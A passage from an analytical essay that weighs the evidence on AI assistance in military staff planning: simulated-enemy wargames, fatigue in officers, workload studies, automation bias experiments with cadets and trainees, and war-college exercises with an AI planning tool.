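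Repetition helps much less if the enemy never considers the dangerous move. League and Dawson compare it to a butcher weighing a steak a hundred times with a thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the situation on the board. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide their forces among several places and try to outnumber the opponent in as many as possible. People beat the language models, whose allocations clustered around obvious number patterns. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model that mirrored human decisions would capture how weird people are.

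Suppose 30 in 100 plans like the ford plan have a serious flaw, and a fifth of those flaws are ones the simulated enemy would never exploit. If a thousand AI runs catch all the others, 70 sound plans and six flawed ones pass, so a plan that passes still has an 8 per cent chance of a serious flaw. Another thousand runs would not change that, but a human game that exposes half of the remaining flaws would reduce it to 4 per cent. A human game alone, exposing half of all the flaws, would leave an 18 per cent chance, so the AI runs are well worth having. But if four fifths of the flaws were ones the simulated enemy would never exploit, the thousand runs would leave a 26 per cent chance, and the single human game would be the better test.

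Nobody knows the real share, and it probably grows when the same model drafts the plan and plays the enemy. If the model assumes that no vehicle can reach the ford from the east, it will leave that side unguarded in the plan and won't attack from there as the enemy. The brigade could use another developer's model for the enemy, though models trained on similar texts may share some assumptions.

A run in which the plan fails is useful even if the simulated enemy is unrealistic, because the staff can ask whether a real enemy could make the same move. A successful run is only as informative as the simulated enemy is realistic. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning without a safety case that others can audit. That is reasonable when a headquarters wants to cite a thousand simulated victories as proof that a plan works. It seems too strict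 for a brigade that wants a list of ways a crossing might go wrong and will check each one.

### Noticing a mistake in the enemy

Errors in a simulated enemy are probably harder to notice than errors in a draft plan. If a plan sends trucks through a flooded ford, an officer can check it against the patrol report. If the simulated enemy fails to attack from the east when the real one would, the record of the game contains no false statement to catch, and the staff can't compare the simulation with the real enemy until the battle. Staffs also have less reason to question a game they have just won.

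Officers do notice some of these errors. The students at the staff college noticed that missiles were missing because they had tables to check against, and Wolfe's experts recognised that the portrayal of Russia was implausible because they had studied the country. A brigade has tables for its guns but may have nobody who knows how the enemy commander it faces thinks. People who play the enemy also have blind spots, and an intelligence officer who helped write the plan shares many of its assumptions.

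None of these trials measured how often staffs miss each kind of error. An experimenter could write a crossing at a flooded ford into some draft plans, make the reserve passive in some simulated enemies, and count how many of each error the officers find. As a simple precaution until then, the intelligence officer can write down the enemy's three most dangerous moves before seeing the AI's game. If the simulated enemy never tries one of them, the staff can order it to make that move and replay the turn.

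## Whether AI help reduces the load on planners

Meerveld and colleagues claim that overload makes staffs plan badly and that AI can reduce the load. These claims need separate evidence, partly because load and fatigue differ. A tool can reduce the load by doing part of the task, but fatigue builds up over days, and an officer who has slept three hours stays tired even with little to do. The experiments relevant to the first claim are mostly about lost sleep.

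### What tired officers miss

Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik (2013), in *The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers’ ability*, tested 62 Norwegian naval cadets in linked ship simulators. Each cadet took part once rested and once after five days on about two and a half hours of sleep a day. The squads heard a briefing and had 20 minutes to plan an operation. Each cadet then had ten minutes to list all the tactical and moral problems that might arise. Rested cadets listed an average of 4.70 tactical problems and 2.96 moral ones. Sleep-deprived cadets listed 3.51 and 2.02, about a quarter fewer tactical problems and a third fewer moral ones.

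On average, the problems that tired cadets did list were not clearly less likely or less serious than the ones they listed when rested. Olsen and colleagues suggest that training makes spotting the obvious problems almost automatic. A tired staff at the bridge would still ask how to reach the ford unseen, but it might not ask what happens if the engineers arrive late. The experimenters did not measure how the operations went, so we don't know whether the shorter lists led to worse results. They cite an earlier experiment by Kobbeltvedt and colleagues, in which outside raters gave lower ratings to the rescue plans that officers made without sleep.

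Preparatory work also suffered in a 1977 experiment on four U.S. Army artillery teams, which Banderet, Stokes and colleagues describe in *Artillery Teams in Simulated Sustained Combat*. The teams worked out aiming data for targets that needed fire at once and for targets they might have to hit later. All four stayed accurate on the urgent targets, though most became slower. Two fell behind on the targets for possible later use. On a scale where 100 per cent means instant processing, one dropped from 77 to 33 per cent within 48 hours, and the other from 77 to 18 per cent within 45. Lost sleep may explain only part of the difference between the teams, because the two that fell behind thought they might have to go on for 86 hours, while the other two expected to stop after about 38. One of the teams that fell behind was also the least experienced of the four. The preparatory job that the teams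 most often left undone was one man's responsibility, and nobody checked his work.

Belenky, Penetar and colleagues give a bleaker account of the same experiment in *The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations*. They write that after about 24 hours the teams stopped updating their maps. When the experimenters asked for fire on a hospital, the teams questioned the request early on but later fired without hesitation.

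Staffs are more exposed to sleep loss than the soldiers they plan for. During two-week exercises at a U.S. Army training centre in California, squads and vehicle crews slept seven to eight hours a night, while those at battalion and brigade level slept little more than four. Belenky and colleagues report that the junior soldiers improved as the exercise went on, while the senior ones could barely follow what was happening by the end.

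In a review of the research, Harrison and Horne (2000) concluded that lost sleep also impairs people's ability to revise plans and handle the unexpected. Washington State University's *Breakthrough study links sleep loss, decision disasters* describes an experiment in which people who had been awake for 62 hours had to respond to some numbers and ignore others. They failed to adjust when the experimenters switched the rule.

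Milder hardship does less damage. In *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress*, Sekel, Beckner and colleagues (2023) gave 48 American servicemen half their usual sleep and food for two days. The men watched short scenarios and typed what they would do, and three graders scored the answers. The scores fell by only 1.7 per cent, although vigilance in the same project fell by 11.3 per cent. The men answered the same 18 scenarios before and after, so practice may have hidden some of the decline. On the first night of an operation, the bridge staff would probably be closer to these servicemen than to the Norwegian cadets, but by the tenth night they might be closer to the cadets.

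### Moral judgement without sleep

If fatigue also damages moral judgement, tired planners are a danger to civilians as well as to their own side. In *The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers*, Olsen, Pallesen and Eid (2010) had 71 Norwegian officer cadets judge five dilemmas, both when rested and when short of sleep. When tired, the cadets reasoned much less from principle and relied more on rules. Self-interested reasoning did not change overall, but it increased among the 24 cadets who had reasoned most from principle when rested. These cadets also lost much of their ability to reason from principle and relied more on rules, while the 23 who had reasoned least from principle showed no change.

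Part of that contrast may be a statistical artefact. People chosen for unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time, rested or not, and people with unusually low scores tend to score higher. That rise could hide a real decline among the 23.

Relying on rules does not always lead to a worse decision. A rule against firing near a clinic protects the patients even when the officer applying it is too tired to think about them. The danger of a bad decision is greater when no rule settles the matter, such as when the staff has to decide which company will take more risk.

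Other results are weaker. Killgore and colleagues (2007), in *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment*, kept 26 healthy adults awake for more than two days. They became slower to answer emotionally charged dilemmas but not other kinds. Some also became more willing to accept solutions that violated their own moral beliefs, but people with high emotional intelligence changed less. *Battlefield ethics training* cites this study as one where lost sleep did not lower the quality of moral decisions. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* reports that people on a mild schedule of night work shifted away from principled reasoning, but much less than the cadets did.

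The first claim is therefore well supported for people who have slept very little for several days, especially when they have to foresee problems. It is less certain for moral choices and for a staff that is merely busy. In a real headquarters, colleagues may also notice what one tired officer has missed, unless they are just as tired.

### More options, or a closer look at one

AI tools are meant to reduce planners' workload partly by producing options quickly, but experienced commanders may have little use for a long list. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders and expected them to compare at least two options before acting, but he reports in *Sources of Power* (1998) that they rarely did. They recognised a fire as a familiar kind, thought of one action that suited it, and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the action or considered the next one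 that came to mind. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision-making, and he also found it among experienced people in other fields, including the military.

A tool that offers ten plans to such a commander may add to the load. The bridge staff has 75 minutes for its wargame, which gives two plans about 37 minutes each. Ten plans would get seven and a half minutes each, or someone would first have to discard most of them. Asking the tool what could make the ford plan fail might help more, because that supports the step in which the commander imagines the plan being carried out.

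Klein's work describes how experienced people decide, usually when time is very short, so it doesn't show that a staff with several hours would gain nothing from comparing plans. Recognition also depends on having seen similar situations before. The personnel in DASH-3, who forgot or misremembered their briefing papers under pressure, were working outside their training and had little to recognise. A newly formed staff that has never planned a river crossing would be in much the same position, and looking at a few different plans might help it see possibilities that a veteran would already know.

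### Ten people and a simulated site

The most direct test of whether a language model lowers the load comes from CAE, a simulation company, and the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) asked ten CAE employees with no military experience to guard a simulated industrial site. The participants had a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. For each threat, they had to send one of these to investigate, then whatever was needed to resolve it. Some threats were attacks; others were false alarms or lost civilians.

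Everyone played four rounds, in an order that varied between participants to even out practice effects. In the two quiet rounds, five threats appeared one after another over ten minutes. In the two busy rounds there were fourteen, and several could be active at once. Participants had an AI assistant in one quiet round and one busy round.

The assistant used three OpenAI models. One wrote an overall plan at the start, another suggested the next step whenever the situation changed, and the third answered typed questions. An eye tracker recorded where participants looked. After each round, participants filled in the NASA-TLX, a widely used questionnaire that asks them to rate the task's mental, physical and time demands, and their own performance, effort and frustration. The ratings are combined into a workload score, and a higher score means the task felt harder.

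| Average result | Quiet, no assistant | Quiet, with assistant | Busy, no assistant | Busy, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Seconds looking at the simulation | 363 | 269 | 386 | 312 |
| Seconds looking at the assistant | – | 109 | – | 92 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |

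The assistant brought no measurable gain. In the busy rounds, people who had it left about two more of the fourteen threats uninvestigated, a difference too large to put down to chance. They resolved about as many threats as before and responded no faster. Workload scores were higher with the assistant at both levels of demand, but with only ten participants that rise was not statistically significant. (Some of the test statistics that Price and colleagues print cannot match the significance levels beside them, so the averages and the direct comparisons between rounds are the safest guide.)

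People looked at the assistant for roughly a minute and a half whether or not they were busy. They could spare that time with five threats, but with fourteen it seems to have made them miss some. They seldom got much help in return, since they typed only about one real question per round. Their average trust rating for the assistant fell from 70 in the quiet round to 52.5 in the busy one.

Most of the assistant's advice looked credible to the researchers, but some was wrong. It placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where the map shows water. It also confirmed that more armed units were available when there was only one. Users had to notice such mistakes while threats were mounting.

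The experiment can't show whether AI reduces the load on planners. With a sample of ten, it could reliably detect only very large differences, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm. The task was also so simple that even perfect advice could have added little, since almost every threat called for sending a suitable unit and leaving it there. The participants were learning the simulation and the assistant at the same time. The assistant had no information about where the units were, and it presented its advice in dense text. Its models are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but users would still have to look away from the map to read their advice.

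Guarding a site minute by minute also differs from writing a plan, because an officer who reads a machine's draft at 20:30 isn't missing events on a live map. The result applies more directly to the next afternoon, when the company is at the ford and the staff has to follow both the battle and the tool at once.

### From producing to verifying

Using an AI tool creates work. Someone has to tell it what the staff wants, check and correct its output, and keep watching for changes. The tool reduces the load only if this work takes less effort than the original task. In *To Offload or Not to Offload*, Lindauer (2026) expects AI to free soldiers from draining routine work, but also asks whether writing the prompts adds to their burden. In the staff college's trial of mission analysis, the two students spent half their time setting up the agents.

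People can check a tool's advice quickly on some tasks. *Impacts of decision support systems on cognition and performance* reports two experiments in which people chose routes for two trucks on an intelligence-gathering task. When each map showed one route and people picked the best two in turn, the tool improved their decisions and lowered the workload they reported. A person can take in a single route at a glance. Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman, in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, also used delivery-truck dispatching as a stand-in for military planning. Such tasks suit experiments because a researcher can calculate the best answer. Nobody can calculate the best choice between the road and the ford, so a staff would have to spend longer deciding whether to believe the tool.

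AI help with searching documents can also be easy to check. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 30 people questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria and 50 news articles, only about a third of which were directly useful. Some had an AI tool that answered questions with references to the full text, so they could check its answers against the articles. Under time pressure, this group produced better assessments than the group without the tool, and its estimates of how likely various claims were to be true were closer to those of experts. This doesn't prove that the work felt easier, but a staff short of time needs better assessments in the same time.

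References make a tool's entries easy to check, but they are little help in finding omissions. Suppose five officers split the 200 pages of annexes and read each page in two minutes. They would finish in 80 minutes. If a tool lists 40 tasks with page numbers, and each takes a minute to check, they need only eight minutes, but they have checked only those 40 entries. If the tool missed a clinic that appears on one page, rereading 40 pages at random would give them a one in five chance of finding it. To be certain, they would have to read everything and lose the time they had saved. This is a realistic worry because omissions made up most of the models' failures in MA-Bench.

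A whole course of action is even harder to check. Someone who receives the ford plan from a tool must work out what it depends on before checking any of it, so drafting can become much faster while the staff's total work barely changes.

The work may also move to different people. Junior officers do much of the drafting, and the operations officer and executive officer review it. If a tool writes the drafts, the junior officers have less to do, but the two reviewers may have more to read. According to Belenky and colleagues, the senior people in a headquarters have often slept the least.

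### Checking a plan when tired

Tired people are poor at noticing what is missing and at questioning a routine request, and checking depends on both. The artillery teams that fired on the hospital could still calculate the shot, but they no longer checked what they were shooting at. A tired staff that moves from writing to checking therefore still has to do the kind of thinking that fatigue impairs.

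Even so, a tool may help an exhausted staff more than a rested one, so a tool that does harm on the first evening could do some good a week later. In the model of flawed plans, the mediocre tool, which produces 300 flawed plans in a thousand, made a rested, expert staff do worse. Suppose the same staff is so exhausted that 520 in a thousand of its own plans would be flawed, and that it catches only one in ten of the tool's flawed plans instead of half. If it still rejects 40 per cent of the sound ones, it ends up with about 431 flawed plans, which is still bad but better than the 520 it would produce alone.

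Whether the tool helps a tired staff depends on how much fatigue harms the staff's own planning. If exhaustion raised the number of flawed plans only from 100 to 200, and checking became just as poor, the staff would have about 332 flawed plans with the tool and 200 without it. These figures are invented, but Sekel's small decline and the Norwegian cadets' much shorter lists suggest that the harm from fatigue could be small or large. A commander therefore cannot tell whether the tool will help just from knowing that the staff is tired.

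Sleep is another remedy, and *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* reports that even a short sleep undoes part of the damage. But Belenky and colleagues describe commanders who woke from four-hour naps feeling no better, usually because they had slept in a corner of a noisy command post. If a tool saves the bridge staff an hour, the commander could send two officers to sleep in a quiet tent before they check the final order. But if the division uses that hour to ask for more plans, the officers stay just as tired.

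A trial of whether AI help reduces planners' workload would need real staffs, some rested and some tired, working with and without a tool. It would also need to plant errors in the drafts and count how many the officers catch, because an officer who signs a machine's draft without reading it would probably report a very light workload on NASA-TLX, a self-report questionnaire. If workload fell with the tool and officers caught as many errors as they did without it, the tool would have relieved them, but if they caught fewer, part of the relief might have come from checking less.

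## Experiments on whether soldiers defer to machine advice

Military staff can trust a tool's advice too much or too little, and both errors have killed people. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile systems killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces them partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to a habit of leaving the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. Accidents cannot show which error is more common, so researchers need a task with a known right answer to find out.

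### A first answer and a second chance

Suppose an intelligence officer studies a photograph of the ford and judges it passable. A tool then reports that it is too deep, and the officer has to decide again. The experimenter knows the real depth and has chosen at random whether the tool gives right or wrong advice. There are four possible results:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
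| The officer switches to it | Correct use | Automation bias |
| The officer keeps the first answer | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

Experimenters need to record an officer's answer before showing the tool's advice, because an officer who ends up agreeing with the tool may have thought the same all along. They also need to mix correct and incorrect advice. If the advice were always wrong, an officer who ignored it out of prejudice would look the same as one who had checked it carefully. Many experiments also attribute some of the advice to a human analyst, to see whether people treat a machine's advice differently.

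### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn gave an aircraft identification test to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with seven or ten seconds for each. In most of the real rounds, an adviser gave an opinion after participants had first answered, and they could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied the adviser at random from round to round. It was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they described it as either extensively tested or still in testing.

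People with the least background in AI changed their answers in an estimated 20 per cent of the rounds with AI advice. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They suggest that novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and people who know it well rely on it about as much as they should.

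But the curve shows only how often people switched their answers, not whether they were right to. By that measure, the most knowledgeable people were the most averse, since they switched even less often than the novices. Participants who had done badly during practice provide better evidence. Among those with little AI background, about half of the switches turned a wrong answer into a right one, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Few people were at that end of the curve, though, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly.

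The task was very hard for most participants. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has no good reason to stick to the guess, so some of the switching to the AI's answer that looks like excessive trust may have been sensible. People who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for people who got none right.

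### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent.

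Those percentages also count trials in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. About half of the advice was wrong, so the chance of being misled by wrong advice was about twice as high as those percentages. Kahn and colleagues modelled only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for differences such as age and sex, and estimated this chance at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. The cadets made only 20 such errors in total, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 12 per cent.

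Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. If about half of the advice was correct, however, the cadets must have rejected nearly nine in ten of the correct recommendations. That is hard to believe of people choosing between two answers under time pressure, so the conclusion is doubtful.

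Another possible explanation is that Kahn and colleagues included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four in nine of those came with AI advice, which makes about 524 rounds. The AI should have contradicted the cadet's first answer in only half of them, but Kahn and colleagues count 516 trials. They count advice as followed only when the cadet changes answers, so a cadet who was right from the start, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. They do acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI.

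The finding about wrong advice is more reliable, because people don't change an answer to match advice that already agrees with it. It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may have helped, but say they cannot prove it. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But the experiment measures how people react to AI advice, and three years of seeing chatbots give both helpful and wrong answers could have made people more or less willing to follow it.

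The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this and for background in AI, and the gap remained. Neither factor predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the result gives little support to the idea that knowing more about AI made the difference, or to the curve in the earlier survey.

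Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The descriptions were fictional, and both kinds of adviser were right equally often. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the cadets were responding sensibly to what the experimenters told them, and officers would probably do the same if their army certified a bad tool. This possibility is a problem for Simpson's view that commanders should comply with a tool once their military knows it to be superior. Kahn and colleagues add that an army could cause such errors without any individual bias, by ordering personnel to trust a tool more than its accuracy warrants.

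Defense One (2026) described the cadets' error as trusting "a mistaken chatbot", but the advice was only a short statement that the aircraft was friendly or hostile. The test also could not detect the other form of automation bias, in which people miss what a machine fails to flag, because cadets could not revise their answers in rounds without advice. This gap is serious for planners because the language models in MA-Bench failed mostly by leaving things out.

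### Strikes that endanger civilians

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, comes closer to a real decision than experiments in which cadets identify aircraft on a screen and don't have to think about who might die. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that armed forces use in targeting. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026). According to the project's outline, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assess intelligence from either AI or human analysts about a target.

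In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from a machine. The gap was widest when the strike was likely to cause heavy civilian harm, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations, but criticizes legal and ethical scholars for often assuming automation bias without evidence.

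This experiment compares trust in AI with trust in people, so it cannot show whether either level of trust is right. Suppose soldiers approve 80 per cent of the strikes that human analysts propose and 70 per cent of those that an AI proposes, but only half of each group deserve approval. The soldiers trust the AI less than the analysts, but they still trust both far too much.

A preference for human analysts can be reasonable. If nobody knows how often the system confuses a civilian with a fighter, it makes sense to ask for more evidence before approving a strike that may kill twenty bystanders. But if the system has a better record than tired analysts, the same caution could lead to more deaths, as supporters of AI help argue. Either way, the size of the preference matters, and an experiment with 2,000 participants can detect a fairly small one.

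The researchers could copy the system's screen, but a headquarters in wartime is much harder to copy. According to the press reports about Gaza, superiors pushed for more targets. Soldiers who hesitate over an AI's recommendation in an experiment might approve it after weeks of that pressure.

### Labels that made no difference

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found neither bias nor aversion. They had 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy play a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team by remote control. Each trainee watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, showing a stranger carrying a rifle or a camera in one set and a gun or a phone in the other. The trainees could click a mouse to shoot, but their orders allowed this only if they had positively identified hostile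 intent. Some clips had labels on objects, like those added by image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly.

The trainees may not have used the labels at all. The experimenters had warned them that labels could be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues suggest that people also prefer to rely on what they see themselves. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues' longer report on the same experiments, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

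The clips with a gun or a phone fit that description. If the published results are read as an ordinary logit model, which converts coefficients into probabilities, they imply that the trainees made the right decision about nine times in ten or more, so labels could have improved little on it. The clips with a rifle or a camera were much harder. In the sharper footage, the trainees were right about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when it was a camera, meaning they shot the person holding it about seven times in ten. Labels could have helped a lot here, but the trainees seem to have been confident in their wrong decisions.

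The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from correct labels, which could have raised that 29 per cent to about 38 without the result reaching statistical significance. Ignoring the labels was also reasonable, since they were wrong as often as they were right. But officers who treated a planning tool that was right nine times in ten the same way would lose most of its value.

### When people do trust too much

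Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people strongly over-trusted AI advice in a simulated drone mission. In their first experiment, 135 participants saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol. Participants tried to recall the symbol, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed or disagreed at random.

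The participants' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3 per cent of their answers, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. These figures imply that they gave up about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. They had some sense of when they were wrong, but they caught only 47 per cent of the robot's errors, close to the half assumed in the model of flawed plans. The robot had told them it was fallible, so such a warning doesn't reliably make people ignore a machine, whatever its effect on the Australian trainees.

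Expertise does not fully protect people either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product a good reputation, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

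Neither experiment tested soldiers, and the difference in results probably has more to do with the tasks than with whether the participants were cadets. In the easier aircraft rounds, the cadets could check the AI's answer against a picture and a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol they had seen for less than a second. Holbrook's participants who kept their answers had been 66 per cent confident in them on average, compared with 49 per cent for those who deferred. People seem to defer most when they are unsure and cannot check the answer.

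People also watch a machine less closely when it has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The usual fear about military AI is that a staff will use a good tool for months, stop checking it, and miss its rare serious mistake. The experiments on soldiers barely test this fear, because they all used unfamiliar advice for a short time. They are good evidence, though, against the claim that soldiers automatically obey a machine.

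### When the answer is a plan

A planning staff has hours instead of seconds to check a tool's output. If the tool gives the depth of a ford as one metre, the intelligence officer can look up the patrol report or send another patrol, so the staff may catch more such errors than the cadets did. The extra time helps much less if the tool predicts that the enemy reserve will stay where it is, because nobody can look that up. A tired staff that doubts its own judgement is in much the same position there as Holbrook's participants.

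It also matters whether people form their own answer before seeing the advice. In the aircraft tests, they answered first, which researchers often expect to protect people against bad advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, for instance, describes an experiment with 150 people based on the hypothesis that they would be less likely to comply with an AI's wrong assessment of a defendant if they made their own judgment first. A staff that starts by asking a tool for a draft has no answer of its own to compare with it and may anchor on it. Experiments that collect a first answer could therefore understate how much planners defer.

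A plan also has many parts, and a staff rarely accepts or rejects all of it. Officers might keep the tool's route, move the guns and rewrite the fuel annex, which would be hard to classify as either automation bias or aversion. After correcting several small errors, they may feel that they have checked the draft thoroughly and miss a serious one, such as a target area that includes a clinic.

Adding reviewers may not make a team more likely to catch an error. Suppose three officers read the draft and each has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the clinic. If they check independently, at least one will notice it about 88 per cent of the time. But if two of them don't check because they assume the legal adviser has dealt with it, the chance is 50 per cent. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) summarises a flight-simulator study in which crews were just as subject to automation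 bias as people working alone. A cockpit crew is smaller than a brigade staff and works much faster, but the finding is a reason not to rely on extra reviewers to catch errors.

None of these experiments included pressure from rank. A captain who doubts the tool's draft may say nothing because the colonel has already praised it, and a captain who thinks the draft is sound may not defend it if the colonel dislikes the tool. In both cases, the staff's reliance on the tool depends more on one senior officer's opinion than on how the average person in an experiment responds to machine advice.

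These differences wouldn't all shift the results in the same direction, so the percentages from the aircraft tests can't simply be applied to planning. In planning, too, reliance probably depends on whether people can check the advice and on what they have heard about the tool.

### Remedies

Explanations are the remedy with the most direct evidence from soldiers, since more detail removed the gap between AI and human intelligence in the Israeli study. Its abstract also reports that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. But an explanation doesn't improve people's judgment if it makes them more willing to accept right and wrong advice alike. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that make users verify the advice work best. At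 the bridge, a tool could give the ford's depth and the time a patrol measured it, and require an officer to confirm that no later report contradicts it.

Training people about automation bias also seems to help. In a flight-simulator study that Kupfer and colleagues summarise, participants who were taught about the bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. Another simulator study found that making people responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions can reduce the bias. This finding supports making each officer sign for the tool's output in her field.

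General lessons about AI are less certain to help. If the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found is real, a short introductory course could take officers who know little about AI and are wary of it to the level of knowledge at which people defer most. This is only a possibility, because their survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. Practice with the tool's actual mistakes seems more useful than a lecture on how AI works, because an officer who has seen the tool confuse two fords knows what to look for.

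A headquarters could also appoint one officer to argue against the draft by asking what would make it fail and which reports contradict it. Making disagreement part of someone's job should make it easier to challenge a plan the colonel likes. But a clever officer can find an objection to almost anything, so the staff might also reject good plans.

No published experiment appears to give real planning staffs both sound and flawed AI plans and measure how many of each they accept. The sound plans are essential because, without them, a staff that rejected every draft would get a perfect score. Some of them should also be surprising, like the recommendation to send a tank into a town. Experimenters would have to establish beforehand that the surprising plans were good, for example by playing them repeatedly against capable human opponents. Otherwise they could not tell whether an officer who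 rejected one was showing aversion or good judgement.

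## What has been observed in staff exercises and in war

Exercises and real operations involve rank, colleagues, tiredness and a whole plan to finish, which most of the experiments lacked. But nobody plants known errors in the drafts, and a second staff rarely does the same work without the tool for comparison.

### A wargame at the Army War College

On 18 July 2025, a U.S. Army War College course for regional headquarters staffs held a wargame set in the Pacific. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI tool running the language model GPT-4o on a classified network. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that the organisers, drawing on earlier trials, at first discouraged the team from using it. The players asked it for solutions as soon as they were allowed to. Its plan looked sound but did not account for the limits on their resources. The players realised this thirty minutes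 into the game, but one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to change course and nearly lost.

So people with time to think can anchor on a machine's plan and defend it even after they know what is wrong with it. The game can't show how often this happens. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and people are more likely to write about an exercise in which something went wrong. If one team in fifty anchored this badly, someone who watched fifty teams would have about a 64 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Wilcox and Metcalf also don't compare the team with one working unaided, which might have clung just as stubbornly to a colonel's first idea.

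In another exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists in training used Donovan while drafting the American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the tool's first recommendation, so they did not simply defer to it. But Taiwan did not appear in their papers, the scenario or the tool's output. The lead facilitator noticed the omission and said students had been leaving Taiwan out since it faded from the news.

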